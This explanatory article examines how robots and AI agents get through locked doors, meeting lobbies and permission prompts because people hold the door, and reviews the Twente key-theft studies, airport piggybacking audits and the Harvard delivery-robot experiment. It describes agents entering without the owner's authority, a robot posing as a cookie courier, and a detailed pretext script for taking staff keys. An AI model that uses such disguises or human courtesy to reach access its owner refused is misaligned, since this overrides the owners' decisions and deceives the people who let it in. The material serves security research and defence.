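# How AI Agents and Robots Gain Access Through Human Politeness

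## What it means to be let in without permission

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, either as software or through a robot body. Agents regularly encounter barriers meant to keep outsiders out, such as a locked door, a login page or the waiting room of an online meeting. Sometimes a person inside lets an agent in even though it has no right to enter. Security specialists are familiar with people getting in this way, as when an employee holds a door for a stranger with full hands or reads out a password to a caller who sounds stressed. Delivery robots, meeting assistants and coding agents can now get in the same way.

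Suppose a delivery robot is waiting with a parcel outside an apartment building. The door opens only to a resident's badge. The company that owns the building has told couriers to use the lockers on the street, and has told residents not to admit anyone they don't know. A resident comes home, taps the badge, sees the robot and holds the door. The robot rolls into the lobby. (Researchers have staged something close to this at a Harvard dormitory.)

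The robot is the agent. The resident is the insider, a person with valid access who can let someone or something else in, whether or not the owner allows it. The company, which is not present at the door, is the owner, the party entitled to decide who may use the building. The resident was willing to let the robot in, but the company had already refused. The resident's willingness does not override that refusal, because a right to enter does not include a right to let others in.

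A badge is a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of a right to enter, such as a key, password, code or access token. A badge reader records that a valid badge opened the door, but not who then goes through. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu, 2022) points out that badge controls keep out random followers but fail when an authorised person accompanies the intruder. It cites an audit in which this often happened while employees were escorting visitors into service rooms.

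Piggybacking means entering behind an insider who knowingly allows it, while tailgating means entering behind one who hasn't consented, usually because they haven't noticed. The robot in the lobby piggybacked. Usage varies, and Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues call both "tailgating", but the difference matters for prevention because a turnstile that admits one entrant per badge tap works against unnoticed followers but does much less against a resident who is willing to tap twice.

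Social engineering means getting access or information by influencing people rather than by defeating the lock or the software. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it more narrowly, requiring an attempt to trick someone. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) includes persuasion and influence as well as deception, but still assumes an attacker who exploits a human weakness. The robot told no lie and may not even have asked to be let in. If it merely stood there and the resident reached for the door, neither definition fits comfortably, though the owner's rule failed as completely as it would have against a con artist.

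### Four conditions

Access is authorized when the person who granted it had the authority to do so and the grant covers the particular agent, task and time. Any one of these four conditions can fail while the others hold.

A cleaner with a master key has the strongest credential in the building but very little authority. When the cleaner opens an office to vacuum it during the Tuesday shift, all four conditions hold. If the cleaner opens the same office for a robot carrying printer toner, the first condition fails because nobody authorised the cleaner to admit others. If the cleaner comes back on Sunday to use the printer, both the task and the time are wrong. The key works in all three cases, and attackers understand this. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues describe an attacker who poses as an employee and persuades the cleaning staff to open up.

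It is harder to decide whether a guest's guest has permission to enter. A resident may normally invite a friend, but if the friend then lets in somebody else, that person has permission only if the invitation gave the friend authority to invite others. Most house rules don't cover this. The sensible default is that it didn't, because the resident chose the friend and can answer for them, but nobody with authority chose the newcomer. A resident may try to pass on the authority by telling the friend to bring anyone, but the owner again decides whether residents can do that.

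A badge can keep working after its holder's permission has ended. If a contractor's job ends in June and nobody updates the access list, the reader will still accept the badge in July, even though the contractor is no longer allowed in. Conversely, a new tenant whose badge hasn't been registered yet has every right to enter but no way to prove it. A neighbour who holds the door for that tenant only saves them a wait. Most people who walk up behind a resident do live there, which is probably why people keep holding doors despite posters telling them not to.

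Many building owners let residents receive deliveries but haven't thought about robots. In such a building, a resident who opens the door to a robot carrying that resident's own dinner may well be within their rights. If the robot is carrying someone else's order, the resident may not be, even though the robot looks the same. A logo, a parcel and a purposeful manner give a robot apparent legitimacy, which means they suggest a proper purpose but don't prove a right to enter.

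### The same door in software

The same parties and conditions apply to software with little adjustment. The approval button in the table below is part of a permission prompt, the message a software agent shows its user to get approval before taking an action.

| Entrance | What opens it | Insider | Owner | A typical shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | A password, code or access token | An employee who gives an agent a personal password | The employer whose system it is | The grant covered the employee and nobody else |
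| Meeting lobby | A click on "Admit" | A host, or a participant with the power to admit | The person or organisation entitled to decide who attends | Whoever clicked had the button but no authority over attendance |
| Approval button | A click on "Allow" | The user at the keyboard | Whoever may decide about the files or account in question | The user controls the laptop but not the company database it can reach |

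How long access lasts is a bigger problem with digital accounts than at a physical door. A resident can see a robot in the lobby and see it leave, but a password still works the next day, and an access token may stay valid long after the task that justified it. A person who means to grant access once can easily grant it for months.

### Five reasons for saying yes

The resident could have held the door for at least five reasons, all of which would look the same on the lobby camera. These reasons call for different remedies, so it is worth asking how to tell them apart.

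Politeness, in the sense that matters here, means saying yes because saying no would be awkward. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* takes over the linguist Robin Lakoff's view of politeness as a way to keep down the conflict that comes with any dealings between people. The theory behind *Should robots be polite?* adds the notion of "face", the public self-image a person wants to preserve, and makes the threat to it depend on the size of the imposition, the social distance between the two parties and the power of one over the other. A flat refusal threatens face. The obvious test is to make refusing socially free, for example by letting the resident decide on a phone upstairs, unseen and with no need to answer the robot. If the yeses fall while the robot's need stays the same, awkwardness was behind them. (A sign on the door would muddy the result, since it gives people an excuse but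 also reminds them of the rule.)

Someone who wants to help a delivery robot cares whether the parcel arrives. If they hear that a porter is already coming to let the robot in, they can walk on with a clear conscience, whereas someone who is merely being polite still feels bad about shutting the door. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, present evidence that machines can make people want to help. They had 244 people label images alongside a chatbot that got the first 12 right and the remaining eight wrong, then apologised and explained itself. People's stated willingness to help the chatbot averaged 4.11 on a five-point scale when it expressed emotion and 3.76 when it expressed little, a difference the researchers attributed to empathy using a statistical model. The effect was modest, the study measured only stated intentions,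 and the help was something like correcting a wrong label, which breaks no rule.

Deference to authority means going along because someone of higher standing seems to want it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a caller who tells technical support that the chief executive has authorised an urgent remote connection. Varying the claimed sender would help reveal deference, but a resident who opens up for a robot from the building's management may be reasonably inferring that management has the right to send it. A better test would name a sender with high rank but no authority over the door, such as a senior executive of a company on another floor.

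Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning or request that has been repeated many times without consequence. The person approves faster with each repetition and misses changes in what the request is for. They may click "Allow" on a twentieth prompt without noticing that it would delete a folder that the first nineteen only read. Someone acting from courtesy or kindness would still be reading the request.

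The remaining explanation is overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than the evidence justifies. The resident might assume that a company robot only goes where it is allowed. To test for this, researchers have to ask residents how likely it is that the robot is entitled to enter, before they decide whether to open the door, and then compare their answers with the facts. Residents who open the door because they greatly overestimate this chance are overtrusting. Those who think the robot probably isn't entitled to enter, but open the door anyway, have some other reason.

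In practice, the reasons mix. For a single piggybacking scenario, Wang and colleagues list courtesy, humility, credulity, openness to experience, friendliness, intuitive judgement and the desire to be helpful, with no way to tell which of them led the person to open the door. Across their 15 scenarios, the most exploited weaknesses are credulity, helpfulness and conformity, with courtesy outside the top three, but that ranking counts labels on a small set of mostly typical cases and is weak evidence about real buildings. One reason can also lead to another. People judge polite systems more trustworthy, according to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), so someone who lets in a courteous robot might be returning its courtesy or might trust it because it was courteous. These are surely not the only reasons, since some people will let a robot in just to see what it does.

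### Are people polite to machines at all?

Politeness can explain the held door only if people feel some social obligation to a machine, or to whoever they imagine behind it. The main reason to think they do is the "computers are social actors" theory, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others developed from the early 1990s. It holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically, even though they know a computer is not a person. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises findings that people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender expectations to it and favoured one presented as a teammate, even while denying that a computer deserved social treatment. If the theory is right, people's own accounts of why they held a door are weak evidence of whether politeness was the reason.

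The founding experiment, published in 1994, drew on a common form of politeness, in which people give kinder answers to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. Participants took a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. Some rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, a large gap, but each group had only ten people.

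Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with a score of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that the effect may hold only for technology people have not yet got used to. A computer that behaved socially in any way was strange in the early 1990s, and now it isn't. That fits the result, but the experiment did not test it, since everyone used the same familiar kind of machine. Heyselaar also mentions the possibility that people today assume all computers are connected and were therefore polite in both rooms. The earlier difference may also have been due to chance, which can easily produce a large difference between groups of ten.

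When researchers at a German military university ran a version of the experiment with a humanoid robot and 107 participants, people who rated the robot to its face found it no more likeable than people who rated it on a tablet (3.05 and 3.09 on a five-point scale). The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Robots ought to be a more favourable case because they have bodies and faces. In *Etiquette equality*, Nass (2004) proposed that the cues that bring out etiquette include language, a voice, a face, apparent attention to the user and a role that humans usually fill.

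*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still recommends the theory as an anchor for thinking about etiquette between people and AI agents. But the broader evidence suggests that "social actor" groups together responses that don't always occur together. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people treat machines and humans who perform equally well. People were clearly less generous and accommodating towards machines, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation across nine studies, but practically as willing to rely on them (a difference of 0.02 across 18 studies). Sharing money in a laboratory game differs from holding a door, and trusting a machine as much as a person is not necessarily overtrust, which depends on how reliable the machine is. Still, the pattern gives some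 reason to suspect that people let a robot into a lobby more out of trust than kindness.

If Heyselaar's novelty account holds for robots, what it means to let one in will also change over time. Politeness towards robots at the door should wear off as they become ordinary. By then, residents will have held the door for hundreds of them without anything going wrong, which is how habituation sets in, so how often robots are let in might hardly change.

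## Office workers who gave strangers their keys

It is hard to interpret how often people let robots in without knowing how often they let in other people. Some of the best evidence comes from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where Jan-Willem Bullee arranged for strangers to walk into offices and ask staff for their keys. More than half of the staff who had not been warned handed over their keys.

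### Two key experiments

Bullee and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, described in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullee, Montoya et al., 2015), 31 "offenders" followed a script and asked 118 employees for their office keys. Before the visits, the researchers warned a random selection of the employees about social engineering with a leaflet and a small reminder. About half of the offenders also claimed authority. Of the warned employees, 37.0% gave up their key, compared with 62.5% of the others. Claiming authority made no significant difference.

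Workers were chosen at random to get the warning, so the gap of about 25 percentage points is good evidence that it worked. But with groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 8 to 43 points. More than a third of the people who had just learned about this kind of trick still gave up their keys.

Twente's offices use electronic keys that staff have to reactivate at a unit elsewhere in the building. The second version instead tested whether people with a longer walk to the unit would be more willing to give their key to someone who offered to go for them. *Physical location of smart key activators* (Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 2018) includes the script that 27 students used on 116 employees. The student claimed to work for Facility Management, mentioned complaints about the locks and asked whether the employee had ever had trouble with theirs. The student said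 the manufacturer had sent a device to test the keys, but admitted not knowing exactly what it measured. After "measuring" the key, the student said the reading had reset it and offered to take it downstairs for reactivation.

Sixty-eight of the 116 employees (58.6%) agreed and let a stranger leave with their key. None tried the key in the lock to check whether it had stopped working, and none went with the stranger to the activator. Bullee told the University of Twente's news service that many handed over a whole bunch of keys, including those to their house and car.

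The order of the script probably mattered. By the time the student asked to leave with the key, the employee had already chatted about the lock and lent the key for a moment. The last request also sounded like an offer of help, so refusing it meant hinting that the visitor might be lying.

The university's ethics board approved the second study. Asking employees for consent beforehand would have ruined the test, so the students returned each key, explained the deception in person and on paper, and asked the employee not to tell colleagues. The students received their targets at random from a list and swapped any they recognised. They never visited the same department twice in a row, in case people talked. These steps made the sample fairer. Nobody in the second study received a warning, so it can't show whether warnings work.

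Both versions took place at one university, and the second covered only scientific staff below the rank of professor. The students were about 21, like many others on campus, so they might do worse at a workplace such as a bank.

Sources give several different sample sizes for these experiments. The thesis summary on the University of Twente's page *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017) lists 162 people, with compliance rates of 36.96% among those who were warned and 58.62% among those who were not. The counts that fit these percentages suggest that Bullee combined the warned group from the first study with everyone from the second.

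| Account | Complied after a warning | Complied without a warning | People included |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key study | 17 of 46 (37.0%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) | 118 |
| Second key study | No warned group | 68 of 116 (58.6%) | 116 |
| Thesis | 17 of 46 (37.0%) | 68 of 116 (58.6%) | 162 |

If so, the often repeated comparison of 59% with 37% is between people in different studies, and loses the benefit of random assignment. The comparison within the first study is better, although the two gaps are similar. The news item gives "almost 200" people for the key experiment and 162 for the telephone experiment, but the thesis gives 162 for the keys and 92 for the telephone, so the news item's writer probably attached 162 to the wrong experiment. The two published key studies tested 234 people in total.

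### How quickly the warning wore off

The telephone experiment looked at how long a warning lasts. Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, had four students ring 48 of Twente's scientific staff and tell them that their computers were sending out spam. The caller reassured them that it was nothing to be ashamed of and that three other people had needed the same fix that morning. Then came a link to a website whose address included the university's name, a request to type in their employee number, and a program to download and run. (The program was harmless.)

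One or two weeks earlier, secretaries in some departments had emailed out a leaflet about telephone scams and handed out card holders that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." The secretaries didn't know they were part of an experiment.

In the unwarned group, 12 of 26 people ran the program (46%). Only one of the 11 people warned a week earlier ran it (9%), compared with six of the 11 warned two weeks earlier (55%). Taken at face value, these results show that the warning was very effective after one week but had no effect after two.

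The groups were too small to support firm conclusions. Both differences involving the one-week group passed the researchers' significance test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each, meaning that chance alone would produce gaps at least this large roughly one time in sixteen. The researchers also assigned the leaflet to whole departments, so one unusually careful research group could have made the one-week result look better than it was.

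The researchers also counted people as unwarned if their department had received the leaflet but they couldn't remember it. This probably makes the warning look more effective than it was, since people who remember security leaflets may be more careful to begin with. It also means that all six people in the warned group who ran the program after two weeks remembered the warning, but apparently didn't connect it with the friendly person on the phone.

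In the thesis's larger sample of 92, 40% of unwarned people complied, compared with 17.2% of warned people. Bullee still concluded that awareness campaigns help only in the short term. That seems reasonable, but the evidence for how quickly the benefit fades comes from a handful of people at one university.

In an article for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, Bullee cautions that repeating the same warning can be ineffective or even counterproductive, and recommends regular training with fresh material, which people should be less likely to tune out. Bullee and Junger (2020) later pooled 19 studies with 23,146 participants and found that training against social engineering helps overall. The better results came from programmes that were relatively intensive and focused on something specific, unlike a leaflet telling people to verify all requests.

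### Following employees through airport doors

The highest success rate comes from US airports. Between December 1998 and April 1999, investigators from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) tried to enter secure areas at eight major airports without permission. They succeeded in 117 of 173 attempts (68%), according to DOT OIG's testimony, *Aviation Security* (2000). Some then boarded aircraft, and in 12 cases they were seated and ready for departure when the test ended.

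Their most successful method was following employees through secured doors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Make Those Airports Tighter*. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) cites an Inspector General's report for the commonly quoted figure that undercover agents piggybacked on airport employees in 71 of 75 attempts (95%). Those 75 were probably among the 173 attempts. If so, all the other methods together worked in 46 of 98 attempts (47%).

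In the testimony, the employees at fault are those who didn't make sure the door had closed behind them or didn't challenge someone following them. Some may never have noticed the agent, so at least part of this was tailgating, and the 95% figure isn't the share of airport workers who agreed to let a stranger in. A Twente employee also had to hand over the key, while an airport worker could let the agent in by doing nothing, which is what people tend to do when they are busy, shy or distracted. That may explain much of the difference between 95% and 59%.

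Later tests had lower success rates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airport security, got into secure areas in 56% of about 3,000 tests in spring 1999. Its agents got in unchallenged 40% of the time at ten airports the following winter, and 31% at 83 airports in February and March 2000. Closer attention probably helped, but the set of airports changed from one round to the next, so the size of the improvement is unclear. At one airport where employees kept letting people through, the FAA demanded a fix. The airport posted guards at the doors, which solved the problem without requiring baggage handlers to confront anyone.

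DOT OIG's *Airport Access Control* (1999) faulted the airports, the airlines, the FAA's oversight and some of its policies, as well as individual employees. All of these tests predate the attacks of September 2001, so the rates are weak evidence about airports today. But DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019), from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, again identified vulnerabilities at airport access points.

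### Why they said yes

When the students in the second key study returned the keys, they asked the office workers why they had or hadn't handed over their keys. Workers who had handed them over said that the story seemed legitimate, that trouble with the locks was a known problem, or that they wanted to help Facility Management solve it. Workers who had refused said that they didn't know the visitor, could reactivate the key themselves, had private keys on the same ring, or had a key that opened several doors.

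Most of the people who complied apparently thought the visitor represented the university, so they were not knowingly defying it. A real employee of Facility Management might well have been entitled to test the keys, so their mistake was to believe the visitor without checking. They complied mainly out of misplaced trust, and partly out of helpfulness. The resident who held the door for the delivery robot, by contrast, already knew the owner's rule.

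Nobody is quoted as saying that refusing would have been awkward, but people may not notice that motive or may not want to admit it. Comparing Bullee's experiments hints that it matters. In a third experiment, 593 employees received a phishing email asking for personal details, and 19.3% complied when the greeting was generic and 28.9% when it was personal. A person can ignore an email without embarrassing anyone. Refusing is harder on the telephone, where 40% of unwarned people complied, and harder still with someone standing in the office, where about 59% did. We would expect this order if politeness made people comply, but the three experiments also used different stories and asked for different things, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

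Convenience was a weaker explanation. Employees who kept their keys worked an average of 27.2 metres from the nearest activator, almost the same as the 26.2 metres for those who gave them up. The number of floors made no difference either. If people had mainly wanted to avoid the walk, those with further to go should have been more willing to give the student their keys.

The evidence on authority is mixed. The first key study found no significant effect, but its sample of 118 people, split roughly in two, was probably too small to detect an effect under about 25 percentage points. *A test of interventions for security threats from social engineering*, which combined a questionnaire with observed behaviour, found that obedience to authority, trust and commitment were strong indicators of whether an attack would succeed. Both results can be right, because some people may be more obedient,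 and so easier to fool, even if a stranger gains little by adding a claim of rank to a story that already works.

Another possibility is that people barely listen to the reason. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. An empty reason (needing to make copies) worked about as well as a real one when the favour was small, but it no longer helped when the person had a lot to copy. The Twente student's vague story about a measuring box was close to an empty reason, but handing over an office key is a large favour, and the employees' own explanations suggest that many of them considered the story and found it convincing. Langer's result probably applies better to holding a door, which takes almost no effort.

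People are also bad at predicting whether they would fall for such tricks. In a survey of Dutch academic researchers that Bullee describes in the CREST article, 3% said they would give their office key to a stranger, and none said they would install software after a cold call. Bullee attributes this to optimism bias, the belief that bad things happen to other people. Part of the gap between prediction and behaviour may come from the question's wording, since "a stranger" sounds much more suspicious than a polite young person from Facility Management with a box. Either way, an organisation that asks its staff whether they would be fooled will learn very little about how they would act.

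Askers make a related mistake. In 2008, Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake found that people asking strangers for small favours expected to need many more attempts than they did. They attributed this to askers thinking about how much trouble the favour would be and forgetting how uncomfortable it is to say no to someone's face. This supports politeness as an explanation more directly than any of the Twente findings, though the favours were harmless and the strangers were free to grant them.

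### From people to machines

In Booth and colleagues' experiment, 19% of the people who met a robot alone helped it into a Harvard dormitory, and 76% did when it appeared to be delivering food. Comparing those numbers with Twente's 59% or the airports' 95% doesn't show whether a robot does better or worse than a person, because the situations differed. The Twente visitors wanted a key and had a long story, the airport agents mostly needed someone not to stop them, and the robot needed a door held open. Apart from the airport figure, Booth and colleagues knew of no research on how often people succeed in piggybacking, and their own experiment didn't include a human asker.

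The people asking at Twente and at the airports were all human. An employee may say yes to keep a human visitor from looking hurt, taking offence or complaining to a manager, and that reason may not apply to a machine. But employees may also be less suspicious of a robot, because few people have heard of a robot burglar. Finding out which matters more would require sending a human stranger to the same door as the robot, with the same parcel and the same words.

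## A robot asks to enter a Harvard dormitory

On eleven evenings in March 2016, Serena Booth, then a computer science student at Harvard, placed a knee-high wheeled robot at the locked doors of two student dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Booth and colleagues published the results the following year, and most later discussion of robots and locked doors draws on them.

The dormitories, Quincy House and Pforzheimer House, each had between 350 and 500 residents and a security guard on duty at all times. Every entrance had a sign against letting others follow you in. Less than a week before the study, every student had received an email about thieves who got into buildings this way. The email was about as recent as the warning that seemed to work on Twente's telephone victims, but it concerned human thieves. Because every student received it, there is no way to tell whether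 it helped.

The robot was a Turtlebot, a low platform on wheels with a camera. It was teleoperated, meaning that a hidden person drove it and chose its lines from a short script. As someone approached the door, a synthetic male-sounding voice said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If the person stopped, the robot repeated itself, and if they ignored it and kept walking, it added "Please?" It could answer questions with "Yes", "No" or "My name is Gaia". (The script also included "Put me down", which the operator never needed.)

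The door closed too quickly for the robot to slip in behind anyone, so it got in only when somebody held the door open or pressed the wheelchair button. Every success was therefore piggybacking rather than tailgating. If people did nothing, the robot stayed out, unlike the intruders at the airports.

Booth tried three versions. In one, the robot waited inside and asked to be let out. In another, it waited outside and asked to come in. In the third, it asked to come in while posing as a courier for Robot Grub, an invented food delivery start-up. It carried a clear box etched with the company's logo and filled with cookies from a late-night shop students knew, and it added, "I am making a delivery."

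The study included 108 people in 72 trials. Forty-seven of them came alone and 61 came in 25 groups, mostly pairs.

| Version | Who met the robot | Trials in which they helped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | Individuals | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| Plain robot asks to leave | Groups | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| Plain robot asks to enter | Individuals | 3 of 16 | 19% | 7–43% |
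| Plain robot asks to enter | Groups | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| Cookie courier asks to enter | Individuals | 16 of 21 | 76% | 55–89% |
| Cookie courier asks to enter | Groups | 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |

Booth and colleagues based the paper on a thesis whose abstract swaps the two rates for individuals who met the plain robot, giving 40% for entering and 19% for leaving. The table uses the published counts.

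### What 72 trials can show

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate which underlying rates fit a small sample reasonably well. They are wide. If Booth had tested thousands of students, each alone with the plain robot, anywhere from 7% to 43% could plausibly have let it in.

Even so, the disguise clearly worked on individuals. The interval for the cookie courier starts at 55%, well above the top of the interval for the plain robot. The best estimate is that the disguise raised the admission rate by 57 percentage points, though the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 25 to 75 points. Location may have affected the result, since Booth ran ten of the 21 disguised trials with individuals at Pforzheimer, where nine of the ten people let the robot in, compared with seven of 11 at Quincy. But chance could easily explain that gap, and the researchers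 report that their main results remain significant using Quincy's trials alone.

The comparison between leaving and entering is much weaker. The researchers expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in, because only a robot coming in threatens the building. People let it out 40% of the time and in 19% of the time, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). The researchers concluded that people were "as likely" to do one as the other, which the data can't support. The true gap could be anywhere from 52 points in the expected direction to 12 points in the opposite one. Reliably detecting a gap of the size they saw would take about 70 people in each version, but they had ten for leaving and 16 for entering.

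This matters because no other comparison was designed to show whether people were thinking about security. Booth, who had expected people to see the robot as a security threat, called the result interesting in *In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school. People may have seen it as a threat, but the experiment was too small to tell. The comparison was also imperfect, since a robot trying to leave a dormitory by itself might look lost or stolen.

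The difference between groups and individuals is larger. Groups let the plain robot in 71% of the time and individuals 19%, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.009 in the thesis). But Booth only assigned people to versions of the robot and didn't control who arrived alone or in a group, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. For example, friends coming home together at eleven at night may be more cheerful and less sober than someone coming back alone from the library.

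A group also has more people who might open the door. Suppose each person has a 19% chance of letting the robot in, whatever their friends do, and that one willing person is enough. A pair would admit it 34% of the time and a group of four 56% of the time. Both figures are below 71%, so being in a group probably did make people more willing. But the 19% is uncertain, which weakens this argument. If the true figure were 40%, pairs would admit the robot 64% of the time even if neither person influenced the other.

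When the robot was disguised as a cookie courier, 80% of groups and 76% of individuals let it in, so the group effect nearly disappeared. The disguise also made little difference to groups, which usually let the plain robot in too. Being in a group and seeing a cookie delivery may each have overcome the same hesitation, so the combination added little. However, only ten groups met the disguised robot, and the test for whether the group effect differed between versions was not significant (p = 0.20).

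### What the cookies changed

People who met the plain robot called the situation "weird" and told interviewers they couldn't work out its purpose. When the robot carried cookies, almost everyone said it was delivering them, and nobody gave an unclear purpose as a reason for helping or refusing.

That changes how we should read the 19%. Some of the 13 individuals who left the plain robot outside may have been guarding their building, but others said they "saw no harm in leaving it". Booth and colleagues suggest that many people had no reason to get involved. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), a study of robots that ask pedestrians for help, found the same on the street, where no lock was involved. Ten participants said they hadn't helped because they were bystanders with no responsibility for the robot. If people at Harvard refused for the same reason, their refusals offer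 little protection, because an intruder only has to give them a reason to help.

Booth's disguise combined the logo, the familiar cookies and the sentence about a delivery, so the experiment can't show which of them persuaded people. The sentence alone might have been enough, just as an empty reason was enough to win small favours in Langer's photocopier study. Sending the plain robot to the door with the words "I am making a delivery" would have been an easy way to test this.

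Questionnaire studies find weaker effects from signs of legitimacy. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people online whether they would obey an unfamiliar robot. When it asked for their identity card, 26% said yes, rising to 38% if they knew that a specialist such as a security guard had deployed it. When it asked them to unplug another robot's internet cable, the figure rose from 32% to 44%. Both increases are 12 points, compared with 57 at Harvard. Handing over an identity card is riskier than opening a door, which may explain part of the difference. The participants were also only imagining the robot, and Bullee's survey suggests that such predictions are unreliable. One participant who heard about the specialist pointed out that the robot could be lying, as the Harvard robot was.

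### Opening the door to a possible bomb

The strangest result is that people helped the robot more often in trials where someone mentioned that it might be a bomb. This came up in 15 of the 72 trials, either at the door or in the interview afterwards. People helped the robot in 13 of those trials (87%), compared with 29 of the other 57 (51%). The idea was plausible because Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, and the researchers didn't think people were joking.

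Taken at face value, this suggests that people who feared a bomb were more likely to open the door. Fisher's exact test on all 72 trials gives a p-value of about 0.02. But helping rates varied a lot between versions of the experiment, and when the researchers took the version into account, the p-value rose to 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Booth and colleagues call this a "trend" towards helping in the published paper, but in the abstract on a Harvard web page they say that people who mentioned a bomb were "just as likely" to help as those who didn't. The second wording is safer, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there wasn't one.

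The interviews may have created part of the pattern. According to the paper's description of its methods, interviewers asked people who had helped the robot, "What concerns or hesitations did you have?" They asked people who had refused why they hadn't let it in or out. A question about concerns prompts people to think about what could have gone wrong, and a bomb is an obvious answer. Someone explaining a refusal can just say they didn't know what the robot was for, without mentioning a bomb. However, the paper implies elsewhere that everyone was asked both questions, so it is unclear how consistent the interviewers were. In another 18 trials, people declined to be interviewed, so a fear of bombs could be counted only if they had mentioned it at the door.

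So some of the 13 may not have thought of a bomb until an interviewer asked about their concerns, when the robot was already inside. Remarks made at the door would be much stronger evidence, but the paper doesn't separate them from later ones.

However, there is some evidence that the questions don't explain the pattern. People suggested in eight trials that the robot might be a prank, and they helped in only three of those. If the question about concerns had prompted helpers to mention every sort of worry, mentions of pranks should have followed the same pattern as mentions of bombs. But suspecting a prank is a good reason to refuse, so people may have mentioned it when explaining why they refused. Eight trials are too few to support a firm conclusion.

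If people did open the door while thinking about a bomb, the result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' main explanation, overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot will neither deceive people nor put them at risk. Someone who thinks the robot may be a bomb doesn't hold that belief. The researchers avoid this problem by counting every successful entry as overtrust, but that makes their explanation true by definition, so the experiment can't show that overtrust was the cause. The field as a whole has this difficulty. *Overtrusting robots*, a review that grew out of a 2020 workshop, criticizes research on the subject for lacking conceptual clarity and a shared framework.

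The interviewers asked people to rate their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5, and those who gave higher ratings were more likely to have helped (a correlation of 0.38). But people gave the rating after deciding what to do about the robot, and someone who has just held a door for a machine has a reason to describe themselves as trusting. Men also reported more trust than women, averaging 3.52 against 2.74, yet the researchers found no sign that men helped more often. If general trust in machines drove the decision, we might expect men to have helped more, though a study this size could have missed the difference.

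Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply with a robot, avoiding the word "trust". Many of the answers had little to do with trusting the robot. Some people said they would follow it in an imagined fire because they didn't know where else to go. Others invented a job for the robot, such as checking that visitors were supposed to be in the building, which made its request seem reasonable. The researchers suspect that people sometimes make up such a story to justify a decision they have already made. A student at the dormitory door, with a few seconds to decide, might similarly have assumed that the robot belonged to a class project.

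### "Do you have swipe?"

One group at Quincy House did ask about permission. Someone asked the plain robot, "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card that would open the door. The operator could have answered "Yes" or "No" but had the robot repeat its request, and the group let it in.

According to Harvard SEAS, this was the only one of the 108 participants who asked about the robot's card, and Booth found that troubling. Most people didn't talk to the robot, though, which makes the lack of questions less damning. Of the 87 participants whom the researchers could classify, 39 spoke to it directly, and the rest may have wondered about its card without saying so. What happened next is more worrying, because the robot's failure to answer a simple question about its card strongly suggested that it didn't have one.

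Even if the answer had been "Yes," the students would have had no way to check who was operating the robot or what that person was allowed to do. Booth and colleagues argue that access systems need to check the credentials of both the robot and any person controlling it.

When the robot spoke to another participant at Pforzheimer House, the student froze, shouted for the security guard and ran to him. The guard could have judged whether to admit the robot, but he knew about the study and let both the robot and the student in. The researchers counted this as a refusal, which seems right because the student had refused and the guard made a separate decision.

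### Politeness, novelty and company

Booth and colleagues suggest that people may see a robot as a social actor and find it rude to keep one out. If so, people would let robots in even when they knew the risk. The experiment wasn't set up to test this, because every version of the robot was equally polite. The robot did say "Please?", but only to people who were already walking past, so their responses don't show whether politeness made a difference.

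Some of the results count against politeness as the main explanation. Thirteen of the 16 individuals refused a courteous request from the plain robot, usually by walking cautiously past it. The average participant never spoke to the robot, even though it had greeted them, which is not polite behavior. The success of the courier disguise suggests that the apparent purpose of the visit mattered more. Still, people may feel ruder obstructing a courier than ignoring a robot with no visible purpose, so politeness could have had some effect once the robot appeared to have a job.

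The researchers also asked people whether they thought the robot was acting autonomously. Those who believed a person was controlling it were more likely to have spoken to it (61% against 33%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they helped it (p = 0.46). If people had held the door to avoid offending a human operator, we would expect more help from those who believed there was one. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people gave their opinions afterwards, and talking with the robot may have persuaded them that a person was controlling it.

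A cleaner test would give people an easy way to refuse without saying no. One student happened to find one, backing slowly away from the robot and going in by another door about 20 metres across the courtyard. If Booth had put the robot where everyone could see a second entrance before it spoke, the number of people taking the detour would have roughly measured how many wanted to avoid refusing it directly.

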